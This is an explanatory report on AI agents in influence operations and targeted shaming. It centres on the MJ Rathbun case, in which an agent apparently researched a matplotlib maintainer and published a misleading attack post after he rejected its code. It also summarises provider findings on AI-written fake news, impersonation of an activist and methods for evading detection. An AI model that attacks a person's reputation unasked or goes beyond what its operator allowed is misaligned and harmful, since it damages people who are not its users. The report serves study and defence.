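# AI agents in influence operations and targeted public shaming: evidence, detection and the limits of defences

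## What AI agents, influence operations and targeted shaming are

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, with tools, a memory and often a schedule, so that it can act without a person prompting each step. An influence operation is an organised effort to shape opinion by deception, and it usually hides who is behind it. Targeted shaming means publishing material about a named person to damage their reputation or pressure them. Both practices long predate AI agents and used to take a lot of human labour. People had to research the target, write and post the material, and often run many fake accounts to make it look popular. Agents can now do much of that work cheaply. It is harder to establish how much of it they actually do and how closely people direct them.

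### How an agent is built

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with access to tools. On its own, a language model only produces text, so it can write an angry letter to a newspaper but can't send it. In an agent, the program gives the model a description of the situation and a list of tools, such as web search, email or a command line. The model's output names a tool and how to use it. The program carries out that step, adds the result to the text and runs the model again, until the task ends. *ASTELD* (2026), a classification scheme for agents, sets four conditions: the system keeps its state from one interaction to the next, plans in several steps towards goals that a user has specified, uses external tools, and can act without a person approving each step. An ordinary chatbot lacks the tools and the lasting state.

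OpenClaw is an open-source program for building such agents, which people install on their own or rented machines. Plain text files define much of what distinguishes one OpenClaw agent from another. The persona file, SOUL.md, describes who the agent is, what it values and how it talks. The agent reads this file at the start of every session, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide from Bau Lab, a university lab. The agent's memory is also stored in files. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, the default instructions for a new agent, provides for daily notes and a longer-term file of facts and decisions, since "mental notes do not survive a restart". Automations wake the agent at intervals. The *AGENTS.md template* suggests checking email, the calendar and social media mentions two to four times a day, and OpenClaw's *HEARTBEAT.md template* gives the operator, the person who sets up and runs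 the agent, a place to list other recurring tasks.

Suppose an operator gives an agent like this an email address, a blog and an account on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, and asks it to contribute to software projects. During a scheduled run, the agent reads its persona file and notes and finds that a volunteer has rejected its code. The agent now has all it would need to attack the volunteer, including a search tool, a record of the dispute and somewhere to publish, although the operator set these up for ordinary reasons.

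The template puts anything the user asked for, including posts, under "Do freely" and public actions the user did not request under "Ask first". But this rule is only an instruction to the model and does not technically prevent it from posting to the blog. The operator can delete the rule, and the template also tells the agent to update the same file when it learns a lesson.

Where the model runs also affects who can monitor its use. Usually a provider, a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, runs it on its own computers and can examine the traffic. If an operator downloads an open-weight model and runs it on private hardware, the developer can't see how it is used.

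### Campaigns, smears and where they overlap

Nimmo (2020), in *The Breakout Scale*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, defined influence operations as efforts that rely at least partly on covert activity to influence public or political debate and decisions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations that used its model Claude, has a slightly wider definition that includes covert attempts to influence individuals' beliefs or behaviour. Such operations often use falsehoods but do not need them. In 2016, for example, Russian military intelligence leaked genuine Democratic Party emails and hid that it was the source.

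Platforms needed a rule that they could enforce without judging opinions, and Meta's answer was "coordinated inauthentic behaviour". Under the current wording of Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy, this means a sophisticated form of deception in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods to escape detection or look authentic. An earlier version also required that they mainly seek to manipulate public debate. Dropping that condition matters for private individuals: a network of invented people that sets out to ruin one person now fits the wording more easily. (On its security overview page, Meta still describes the term as being about public debate.)

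The rule concerns deception and coordination, whether or not software is involved. *It is not all automated and false* (2026) studies how accounts suppressed the #MahsaAmini protest movement on Persian-language Twitter. It points out that accounts run partly by humans take part in such campaigns alongside bots, and hypothesises that ordinary citizens and politicians using their real names may do so too. It therefore proposes estimating the probability that an account belongs to an inauthentic campaign, instead of the probability that it is a bot.

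The terms for attacks on individuals are older and mostly legal. Harassment is unwanted conduct, usually repeated, that intimidates or distresses someone. Meta calls it "brigading" when many accounts coordinate to flood a person with messages or comments to silence them. Doxxing is publishing someone's private or identifying details, such as a home address, without consent. Defamation is, roughly, telling others a false statement of fact that damages a person's reputation, though the exact test varies by country. A doxxing post can be accurate, and a single polite but false accusation can be defamatory without being harassment. Targeted shaming can involve any of these, or none if the material is true, already public and published once.

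A smear can be part of a larger campaign or stand alone. Anthropic traced an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia to a technology company in Istanbul. It found that the platform's operators had run about a thousand fake accounts on X and fabricated intelligence dossiers accusing an opposition politician and civil-society organisations. A stand-alone smear can be a single blog post by one agent about one target. If that agent posts under a single account that openly belongs to an AI, there is no network and perhaps no false identity, so a rule against coordinated inauthentic behaviour probably does not cover it.

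### The stages of a campaign

Investigators often describe campaigns as chains, because breaking one link can disrupt the rest. Several versions compete, and *Influence Operations in Social Networks* (2025) traces how two of them merged in 2022 into a framework called DISARM. The version that fits both campaigns and personal attacks is in Nimmo and Hutchins's *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (2023). Its ten links cover harassment and scams as well as influence operations, and an operation can skip some of them. The chain starts earlier than most because, they argue, an attacker has probably had to obtain an internet address, an email address or phone number, and an account before researching a target on social media.

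Six broader stages are enough to judge what an agent can take over: choosing and researching targets, creating personas and accounts, writing, publishing, amplifying and adapting.

Agents are well suited to research, which is largely reading and sorting. In an operation that Anthropic linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, the actors collected material from more than 500 social media channels and grouped people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history. In *Channeling Augustus*, Yayboke, an executive at an AI company, argues that the United States should use agents this way abroad, to keep lists of influential sources current and to suggest whom to address and when. The article does not test this proposal. Choosing targets seems more often to remain a human decision. In the hacking operations that Anthropic investigated, people stayed heavily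 involved in selecting targets and reviewing results.

A model can invent a biography and keep a consistent voice for as many personas as the operator wants. Getting accounts for them is harder, because platforms ask for phone numbers and look for suspicious patterns. In the Malaysian operation, Claude helped build the software that managed the accounts, which generated ordinary-looking activity on each account for a period before the operation used it.

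AI most obviously saves work at the writing stage. A French advertising agency used Claude to help fill about 70 invented news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Publishing then takes only a posting tool or a short script. For amplification, the agency's network had more than 250 commenting accounts on X. An agent can word each account's comments differently, which makes copies harder to spot. It cannot supply a real audience, and most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible response.

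In the last stage, adapting, a person or an agent looks at how the public and the platforms reacted and changes the plan. An agent could in principle do this continuously. The clearest example in Anthropic's report comes from espionage, where agents working for a Russian-speaking hacker checked whether security products recognised his malware and rebuilt it until the products no longer did. In the MEK-linked operation, by contrast, people updated the agent's instructions on banned words and on avoiding detection.

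An attack on one person needs only some research, a text and a place to publish, so a single agent might manage it even if no agent could run an influence campaign.

### Four levels of autonomy

When an operation is attributed to AI, the share of the work done by people can vary widely. At the assisted level, a person directs each piece of content. For example, Anthropic found someone in Kenya who supplied political talking points and hashtags and had Claude turn them into batches of exactly 50 tweets, written to look spontaneous.

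At the scripted level, a fixed pipeline replaces the person at the keyboard. Someone in rural Bangladesh wrote a program called fake_news_3.py, which requested 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 image prompts from Claude at a time. Another script queued the finished videos on YouTube. The process needed very little supervision and left the model very little to decide, because the program fixed the order of the steps.

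In delegation, a human sets the goal and the agent works out the steps. The MEK-linked operation comes closest to this. Its members shared an agent platform with long-term memory files, which let the agent keep producing content without a person directing each session. They also had it imitate a real activist in live conversations with his contacts, using about 8,400 of his Telegram posts. The delegation was partial, because a committee approved material.

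An undirected act is one that no human asked for. In the best-known possible example, an AI agent published an attack on a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used plotting library, after he rejected its code.

Evidence for one of these levels does not carry over to the next, because each level requires something the previous one does not. Ten thousand scripted articles are not evidence that a model can choose a tactic, since the script would have produced them whatever happened in the world. To show delegation, an investigator needs to see the agent respond differently to different events without new instructions. To show that an act was undirected, the investigator has to establish that no person asked for it. The published text cannot show this, so the investigator needs the operator's messages, the persona file, the agent's memory and the logs. Even these may leave the answer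 unclear if nobody ordered the attack but somebody wrote a persona file that made one likely.

Conversely, if an agent writes one vicious post unprompted, that does not show it could keep a hundred personas consistent for a month.

Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, use a different classification, which runs from AI-assisted content through coordinated synthetic personas and adaptive multi-agent campaigns to swarms that revise their own intermediate objectives. They warn against mistaking coordination for autonomy. An AI swarm needs several persistent agents that adapt to feedback and divide the work, so accounts that only repost central messages on a timetable are coordinated but are not a swarm. They found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. The classification covers campaigns,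 so a lone agent acting on a grievance does not fit naturally into it.

Published ratings of autonomy also need some care, because they can use different criteria. *ASTELD* puts OpenClaw's design as high as level four of five, where an agent carries out complex goals from start to finish. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents that could send email, run commands and manage files, places them at only level two on a scale from zero to five, because they did not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them and hand it back. The two ratings are compatible because the first describes what the software permits, while the second also requires judgement about when to stop. The worrying case is an agent that has broad permissions but little of that judgement. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes autonomy, meaning independence from the user, from capability, meaning performance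 on tests.

Hackers directed every step themselves in several of the most serious intrusions in Anthropic's report, so more autonomy does not necessarily mean more harm.

### The Breakout Scale

Researchers who find a live influence operation can rarely measure whether it has changed anyone's mind. Nimmo proposed judging its importance by how far its material visibly spreads beyond the community where the operators first planted it. Each jump to a new audience is called a "breakout".

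| Category | How far the operation has spread | An example from Nimmo |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | A Polish operation that produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and died within hours |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms with no breakout | Spamouflage Dragon, a pro-Chinese network whose posts drew reactions only from its own accounts |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The Pizzagate conspiracy theory, before the press reported it |
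| Four | Mainstream media | An Iranian fake story about Qatar's World Cup, which Reuters briefly carried |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians repeat it | The musician Roger Waters calling Syria's White Helmets rescue group fake |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The 2016 email leak, after which the Democratic Party's chair resigned |

A rating applies to one moment and can later rise or fall. It measures only potential impact. In 2016 Russian operators organised two opposing rallies in Houston and told one side to bring firearms, which puts the operation in Category Six, although fewer than a dozen anti-Muslim protesters came, about 60 people opposed them, and nobody was hurt. Hostile coverage also counts towards the rating, because it still carries the message to new people. A newspaper that reports a smear to debunk it can lift the smear to Category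 Four.

The scale works less well for operations that are not meant to reach many people. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes this criticism and proposes also measuring individual conversations and entry into communities. Anthropic, for example, rated the MEK-linked operation Category Two, although it had compiled psychological dossiers on dozens of people in Iran and was talking to some of them under a stolen identity. The problem is worse for targeted shaming, since a false post that only the victim's employer reads is a Category One event, yet the victim may lose their job because of it.

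### What each kind of evidence can answer

Nimmo and Hutchins stressed that no single group of investigators sees a whole operation. A detailed record of one attack can show what an agent did and in what order, but not how often agents do this. AI companies have the prompts, so their logs can show what people asked for and how much they left to the model, but Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see what happens once an operation goes live. Platforms and governments can see the accounts, the links between them and how their content spreads, but often have to infer what part a model played.

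Simulations can test whether agents coordinate without anyone directing them, at least among simulated users. Safety tests give a model the means and opportunity to attack someone and record what it does. They measure its behaviour under those conditions, not how often it attacks people in ordinary use. Only studies of human readers can show whether the resulting content persuades anyone or damages the person it names. Detection methods have to be judged by their error rates, on real accounts where possible. Tracing an agent to its operator depends on which records providers and platforms keep and will hand over. What the victim can then do depends on the law and the platforms' rules.

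## The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python library matplotlib. Shambaugh wrote four posts about the case, the agent left a public log of its actions, and its anonymous operator eventually came forward. Few attacks on a private person are this well documented, but it is still not certain who decided to carry out this one.

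### From a rejected change to an apology

Matplotlib has about 130 million downloads a month, and volunteers called maintainers decide what goes into it. Outsiders propose changes on GitHub through "pull requests", which a maintainer reviews and either merges or closes. Shambaugh (2026) explained in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that coding agents had brought a surge of poor proposals, so the project required a human behind each one who could show that they understood the code.

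On 10 February MJ Rathbun opened a pull request that replaced one function for stacking columns of numbers with a faster alternative. According to Rathbun's *First Open Source Contribution* (2026), a routine post on the agent's blog, its first attempt replaced all 52 uses of the function across 20 files and broke the build almost at once. A narrower version changed three files and, on the agent's own benchmark, cut the running time by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds.

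Shambaugh closed the pull request because the agent's website identified it as an OpenClaw agent and the maintainers had reserved the task for people. He had found the possible speed-up himself. He explained in his second post, *More Things Have Happened*, that he had spent longer describing and benchmarking it than the fix would have taken, so that a beginner could have an easy first contribution. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they would not have merged the code from anyone.

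The agent's log, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), describes its response under the heading "Counterattack". The agent looked up Shambaugh's record on GitHub and found at least seven of his performance improvements that matplotlib had merged. It singled out the fact that matplotlib had accepted his 25% speed-up but not its own 36% speed-up. It then wrote and published a blog post and linked to it from the closed request. The first link was wrong, so it deleted the comment and posted a corrected one. Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)* (2026) puts the time from rejection to publication at 30 to 40 minutes.

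The post, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", ran to about 1,100 words. It claimed that Shambaugh had felt threatened by an AI that could do his work and had lashed out to protect "his little fiefdom". "It's insecurity, plain and simple," it said. It called the rejection prejudice and used personal information found online to argue that he was "better than this". Shambaugh said that some details were invented. The post probably misled readers more by omitting that the task was meant for beginners, since the comparison of 25% with 36% looks damning only without that context. The agent had at least some of this context, because its log includes Shambaugh's remark that the issue was for human contributors.

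Several maintainers replied in the thread. Shambaugh told the agent that publicly accusing someone of prejudice was a wholly inappropriate response to having its pull request closed, but offered it "grace". An apology that began "I crossed a line in my response to a Matplotlib maintainer" appeared on Wednesday 11 February. The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026) pointed out that either the agent or its operator could have written it. The agent continued to submit code to other projects.

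### The operator's account

Nobody claimed the agent for six days. Then the operator published an anonymous statement, which Shambaugh quoted at length in his fourth post, *The Operator Came Forward*. The operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw in an isolated virtual machine, with its own accounts, so it could not leak the operator's personal data. The operator also switched between models from several providers, so no single company saw everything the agent did. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists the model behind the attack as unknown.

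The operator managed the agent mostly through scheduled tasks. They had it create its own reminders to check for mentions, find projects, write code, open pull requests and answer comments. They also told it to blog frequently about its work, since reading a blog was easier than receiving messages. By their own account, the operator contributed only replies of five to ten words, such as "what code did you fix?" They usually answered "you respond, dont ask me" when the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests.

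OpenClaw's default "Ask first" rule does little when an operator requests frequent posts about events on GitHub and tells the agent not to ask about replies. Even if MJ Rathbun still had that rule, the agent could have treated a post about a rejected pull request as requested work.

The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. One sentence of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but it comes between two denials, so the operator probably left out a "not". When the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator replied only that "you should act more professional". The operator therefore knew early on that something had gone wrong, but left the agent running and did not explain why. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology: "If this 'experiment'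 personally harmed you, I apologize."

Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record. By the time he published his fourth post, the account was inactive. The last post on the agent's blog, titled "My Internals – Before The Lights Go Out", was about its configuration.

### A persona file without a jailbreak

The operator also released the persona file. It opens by calling the agent important and adds "Your a scientific programming God!" Short instructions then tell the agent to have strong opinions, call things out, swear when it fits and champion free speech. One says "Don't stand down" and not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate you". The file also calls for "charm over cruelty". Under "The Only Real Rule", it forbids leaking private material and being "an asshole", and says everything else is "fair game".

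Shambaugh found no sign of a jailbreak, a prompt devised to get a model past its safety training, often through layers of role-play or strings of odd characters. He argued that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a piece if someone asked for it on their websites, though he did not report testing this. But an agent can produce such a piece without anyone asking for it. Reading a public record of contributions is ordinary research, the operator had already asked for blog posts, and programmers routinely leave links in discussions. Each step was harmless or at least permitted, but together they amounted to an attack on a named person. The one rule that might have stopped it was "Don't be an asshole", and whether that covered a post about injustice depended on the model's interpretation.

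In a March interview with an actuarial magazine, published as *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* (Weiss, 2026), Shambaugh said he did not think the agent had gone far "outside the rails". A language model given a role continues it coherently, and the internet has plenty of examples of proud, opinionated people who retaliate when slighted. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by giving the same agent a milder file and the same rejection.

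It is also unclear who wrote the file. Human-looking mistakes, such as "1st ammendment", suggest that the operator wrote some lines. Others read like AI text, and OpenClaw's default persona file includes an invitation for the agent to revise it as it learns who it is. The operator could not say when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had appeared or changed, and mentioned that the agent had spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, early on. Shambaugh suspects that the operator supplied several lines and the agent edited and added to them. He had asked for the file's history, which could settle the matter, but the operator provided only one version.

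The lack of a jailbreak is weak evidence about whether a person ordered the attack. One reader of Shambaugh's second post objected that an operator who wanted a hit piece would have asked for an emotional response arguing against discrimination, rather than asking for a hit piece outright.

### Who decided on the attack

Shambaugh had publicly asked for help analysing the agent's activity, and a reader, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to extract it from GitHub. In his third post, *Forensics and More Fallout*, Shambaugh reported that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack came 8 hours into this 59-hour stretch.

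The texts also contain clues about who wrote them. The agent published posts of around 1,000 words back to back, with more research than a person could have done by hand in the time. The posts have the bold type, lists, dashes and short leading questions typical of AI writing, while the operator's statement rambles and has spelling mistakes. The agent's posts use straight apostrophes and the operator's statement uses curly ones, which suggests that the operator used a word processor.

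Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without the operator instructing, reviewing or approving it, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human posing as an agent wrote it.

A small calculation, with numbers invented for illustration, shows how much of this the activity record can support. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability of each explanation by the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose someone starts by giving a human impostor a 20% chance and considers a directed and an undirected agent equally likely, at 40% each.

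| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of 59 hours of steady activity | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, attack not directed | 40% | 0.60 | 0.240 | 52% |
| Agent, attack directed by the operator | 40% | 0.55 | 0.220 | 47% |
| Human with no agent | 20% | 0.02 | 0.004 | 1% |

The impostor explanation becomes very unlikely, because hardly anyone can post at regular intervals for two and a half days. The probabilities of the other two explanations barely change. An agent would work round the clock whether or not its operator typed one extra sentence in the eighth hour, so the record fits both almost equally well. Different starting numbers would change the last column, but not the near-tie in the third.

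The activity record also doesn't rule out that an operator let the agent code on its own and stepped in only to write or prompt this post, a possibility The Register raised. In the interview with Weiss, Shambaugh accepted that someone could have been steering the agent part of the time, though not all of it. The style and speed of the post are evidence against an operator writing it by hand, but not against an operator prompting it.

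The remaining evidence would have to be about three and a half times as likely if nobody had directed the attack as if someone had, to move the table's 52 against 47 to Shambaugh's 75 against 20. He listed quite a lot of other evidence. The operator denied involvement, but an operator who had ordered the attack would also have good reason to deny it. The persona file in the operator's statement matched the one the agent had posted, apart from a few missing lines at the end, but the operator controlled both. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which does not look like trolling, but the apology may have followed the operator's message about acting more professionally. Shambaugh also argued that an attentive operator would have taken the post down after the apology, but The Register found that it had already gone and could not tell who had removed it.

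There are also reasons to doubt the operator's account. The operator waited six days, stayed anonymous and released no logs, and the statement and persona file could be inventions. Somebody also launched a cryptocurrency named after the agent within an hour or two of the story taking off on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. Profit from the cryptocurrency could have been a motive for staging the incident, but Shambaugh thought it more likely that opportunists with no link to the operator had launched it.

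None of this evidence looks strong enough to settle the question. The 75% is a reasonable judgement by someone who knows the case better than any other outsider, but it depends heavily on how likely he thought such behaviour was to begin with. The agent's own statements help little. In one comment it said it had received corrective guidance only after the incident, but it also seemed to say that it had deployed itself and given itself that guidance. Shambaugh called the comment confused and gave it little weight.

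Even if the operator told the truth, the attack was "undirected" only in a limited sense. The operator had delegated both the blog and the replies to maintainers to the agent but, by the operator's account, nobody asked it to use them to attack someone.

### The sceptics and the Moltbook study

Doubts about the agent's independence appeared within a day of Shambaugh's first post. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, thought the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do on its own, but noted that it is trivial to prompt an agent to behave this way while keeping full control. Daniel Feenberg, commenting on the security writer Bruce Schneier's post *Malicious AI* (2026), objected that without the prompt, nobody knows whether the agent acted unsupervised. A reader of Shambaugh's fourth post noticed that the attack's tone was very different from the rest of the blog,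 and suggested that the operator had been role-playing through the agent and had taken the rejection personally. The tone did change, but as far as the posts show, this was also the first time a maintainer had rejected the agent for being an AI, so an undirected agent might have changed its tone too.

The best quantitative support for the sceptics comes from Moltbook, where agents had appeared to found religions and declare hostility to humanity. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to test whether people were behind this. OpenClaw wakes an agent on a regular cycle, so an agent left to itself should post at fairly even intervals, while a person who steps in makes them uneven. Li measured the unevenness with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. Four gaps of 30 minutes give a coefficient of zero,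 while gaps of 1, 2, 3 and 200 minutes give about 1.7.

Li applied the measure to 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 agents over fourteen days, and classed only 15.3% of the active agents as autonomous. Another 54.8% were human-influenced, according to a summary of the study by the technology writer Greyling, which leaves about 30% in neither group. Li also examined six viral episodes. None came from a clearly autonomous agent, the magazine Complex reported. Three were traced to accounts with irregular timing, one was mixed, and two involved accounts that had posted too little to classify.

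The study classified 54% of Moltbook's agents as "human-influenced", meaning that their timing suggested that a person had intervened. That category includes real agents that people prompted, so the study supports the explanation that an operator directed the attack more than the explanation that there was no agent. Shambaugh misread the figure as the share of Moltbook's activity produced by humans masquerading as bots.

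The base rate could make a large difference to the odds that the attack was undirected. Human-influenced agents outnumbered autonomous ones by about 3.6 to 1. If that ratio were the starting point for MJ Rathbun, the evidence as a whole would have to favour an undirected attack by about 13 to 1 to reach Shambaugh's odds. That starting point is probably too harsh, because a person who influences an agent now and then has not necessarily ordered any particular post. But the sceptics are right to stress a selection effect. People hear about the most dramatic things that agents do, and a person who wants attention can make an agent do something dramatic.

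Timing can't settle the matter for MJ Rathbun. Much of its GitHub activity was replies to other people, and Shambaugh plotted the activity by time of day and thought the pattern reflected when American users were awake. If so, uneven gaps would show only that people were talking to the agent. An operator can also add an instruction to a scheduled run without changing its timing.

*When Agents Talk* (2026) takes a position between the two camps. It describes Moltbook's agents as programmable personas whose beliefs, tone and topics come from files that people write, though some operators give their agents more latitude than others. That description fits much of what the operator described, but it fits less well if the agent wrote the most combative lines of the file.

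### The invented quotations and an unusually prepared target

The first posts about the case soon led to a second incident, in which Ars Technica, a technology news site, ran an article with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that he had never written or spoken. His blog blocked AI programs, and he guessed that a reporter had asked a chatbot for quotations and that the chatbot, unable to open the page, had made up plausible ones. Ars Technica admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations and retracted the article. Its senior AI reporter apologised.

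The retraction's wording, that the story "did not meet our standards", led some readers to doubt that the attack had happened, and Shambaugh asked the site to state the specific reason for retracting it. He still saw the episode as an example of accountability working, because readers knew whom to blame and the publication had a reputation to lose. He could find no similar way to put pressure on the agent.

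Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog rather than to his account of events or the full thread. He concluded that the attack had been effective. This is weak evidence of persuasion, because he counted informally, commenters are self-selected, and some may already have disliked the ban on AI contributions. In the thread itself, by contrast, the agent's comment linking to the attack drew 7 thumbs up and 245 thumbs down, according to Longterm Wiki.

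The attack seems to have done Shambaugh little personal damage. He called it defamatory in his posts, but a month later he told Weiss that he did not consider it libellous, because the false parts had done him no material harm. He also said it had not bothered him personally, but he was concerned about what others might believe, including an employer who asks a chatbot about a job applicant.

He was well placed to cope. He had experimented with coding agents and followed OpenClaw's spread, and he recognised the author as an AI agent before the attack appeared, so he never had to wonder whether an obsessive stranger meant him physical harm. He had already removed his personal details from data brokers, frozen his credit reports and taken care over what he published under his own name, which left less for an agent to find. He could also spend hours drafting a reply immediately. In the interview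 he attributed part of the outcome to luck, because this agent openly identified itself as an AI and wrote in a recognisably artificial style. The same 1,100-word attack from a better-disguised agent would have been harder to handle for someone without his knowledge.

### How far one case reaches

Shambaugh knew of no earlier attack of this kind outside the laboratory, where models had resorted to blackmail in staged tests. Others cited looser precedents. Willison recalled that in December 2025 agents from AI Village, a public experiment with AI agents, had sent well-known programmers unsolicited messages as "acts of kindness", which wasted people's time but did not attack anyone's reputation. The Register mentioned an Australian mayor and an American radio host who had accused ChatGPT of defaming them. In those cases, a chatbot had answered users' questions and had not published anything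 by itself. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the software project curl and receives many AI-written reports, told The Register that the senders often argue back but that he could not recall a personal attack.

The AI Incident Database's editors link the case to one other incident, the Ars Technica article. This does not show how common such attacks are, because the database contains only incidents that people notice and report, and a victim may not realise that an agent wrote the post about them.

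The case does show that the tools available in February 2026 were enough for such an attack. Within hours, an agent running on free software researched a private individual, wrote an accusation, published it and shared it with his colleagues. Under the two more likely explanations, either an operator can order such an attack with little effort or an agent can start one unasked, so Shambaugh thinks the exact degree of autonomy matters little to potential victims. It matters more for prevention. Better supervision by the operator would have been no protection if the operator ordered the attack, but a rule that a person must approve each post would probably have stopped it if nobody did.

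*Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) uses the case as its example of harm to people who are not users of the system. It quotes a complaint from the developers of SymPy, another Python library, that their AI policy assumed a responsible human behind every contribution, a gap that one incident is enough to reveal.

This single case is not enough to estimate how often agents respond to rejection this way. Shambaugh wrote that OpenClaw had reached hundreds of thousands of personal computers, but nobody knows how many of those agents had a blog, were rejected and did not retaliate. One run also cannot show which factor made the attack likely, because the model, the line about being a god, the time on Moltbook and the habit of blogging were all present together. Finding out would take many runs of the same rejection, changing one factor at a time.

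## What AI companies have found in their own logs

No outsider has seen the prompts behind the attack on Shambaugh, and the operator switched between providers, so no single company has all of them. When an operation runs on one company's models, that company has the prompts. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published investigations based on such records. These investigations describe many attacks on named people, but none that an agent started by itself. People set the goal in every influence operation they describe.

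### From planning to publication

An AI provider can see an operation while the operators are still planning, choosing targets and writing, whereas a social media platform usually finds it once its posts are circulating. Prompts can also show intent, which outsiders normally have to infer. The person behind the Bangladeshi fake-news program wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Staff of three Iranian state propaganda bodies used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide their locations but repeatedly named their institutions and roles while talking to Claude.

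Anthropic cannot directly track the material once the operators publish it, so it has to search the open web for text that matches what Claude wrote. It found an exact match in a post on the X account of Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet. Matching is harder when operators rewrite the text or turn it into video, and Anthropic could not identify all the channels that carried the Bangladeshi material.

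Anthropic's first threat report, in 2025, described one network that sold influence as a service. The September 2026 report covers nine influence operations, run by commercial sellers, state bodies, an exiled opposition movement and individuals. The table lists five of them. Anthropic assigned the Breakout categories, but the levels of autonomy are inferred from its descriptions of the work.

| Operation | Who ran it, according to Anthropic | Closest level of autonomy | Breakout category |
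|---|---|---|---|
| Network of about 70 fake news sites | LKM Company, a French advertising agency | Scripted | Two |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company | Scripted, with assisted work on dossiers | Two |
| Fake-news pipeline in Bangladesh | One person in Gaibandha District | Scripted | Three |
| Shared agent used against Iranians | People linked to the MEK and its political front, the NCRI | Partly delegated | Two |
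| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | One account holder, linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Assisted, with standing instructions | Three |

None of the five gave a model as much freedom as some hackers in the same report did. In several hacking cases, groups of agents broke into systems and stole data for hours or days with little supervision.

### Two news factories

LKM Company's network had Claude write original articles and rewrite stories by real journalists. Sometimes it slanted the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences. Each site had invented reporters and a matching X account. The prompts required a fixed format with exact lengths and a set number of links, so that software could publish the results in bulk.

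This regularity also left traces. All the sites shared one technical deployment, and on 11 September 2025 they published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Anthropic thinks the network may have served a customer with a stake in that conflict, but could not identify one. It describes a heavy focus on Congo, although only 318 of the 8,913 articles it counted, less than 4%, were about the country. The better evidence is that most of the fake personas that followed the network's X accounts in its first weeks had ties to Congo.

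One person ran the Bangladeshi operation, rotating through 29 Claude accounts to get round usage limits and avoid detection. Claude produced at least 1,500 headlines, 300 false stories and 1,500 image prompts, or about 100 runs at the program's fixed batch size. The videos praised the Awami League, out of power since the July 2024 uprising, and accused its opponents of being foreign agents. The operator aimed the videos at rural supporters who could not read well, assuming they would take them for real news. Anthropic found no proof that the party had directed or paid for the work.

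Anthropic calls this pipeline semi-autonomous, but Claude had almost nothing to decide because the script was fixed. The case is evidence of how much false news one person can produce with few resources, but it doesn't show what an agent can do.

### Profiles, impersonation and invented allegations

The other three operations in the table were aimed more at particular people. BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri's platform combined census and electoral data to target voters in all 222 Malaysian constituencies on race, religion and royalty. A dashboard let the user set how many artificial views each target would receive, and one request was for a million views on the prime minister's account to support him.

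Anthropic states that the operators entirely made up the allegations in their dossiers on an opposition politician and civil-society groups. As evidence, it says that Claude's own research found no corroboration for claims about named individuals. That alone would not prove fabrication, since a true allegation can also be absent from the web, but the investigators may have seen the operators invent the allegations in their prompts.

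The MEK-linked agent impersonated the activist in private political conversations with his contacts. After it had learned to copy his writing style, the operators told it in Persian that it was now that person. As far as Anthropic knows, none of the contacts realised that they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operators based their psychological dossiers on about 52,000 archived messages from these conversations. They also used the impersonation accounts to send a fabricated news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. At least four of the people running the campaign worked for the NCRI's official media, but Anthropic could not verify how far the organisation's leadership controlled it.

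This combination is worrying because it can harm individuals even if nothing is published. Someone else spoke as the activist to people who trusted him, and those people may have revealed political views that are dangerous to hold in Iran. An outsider looking for suspicious posts would have found little of this.

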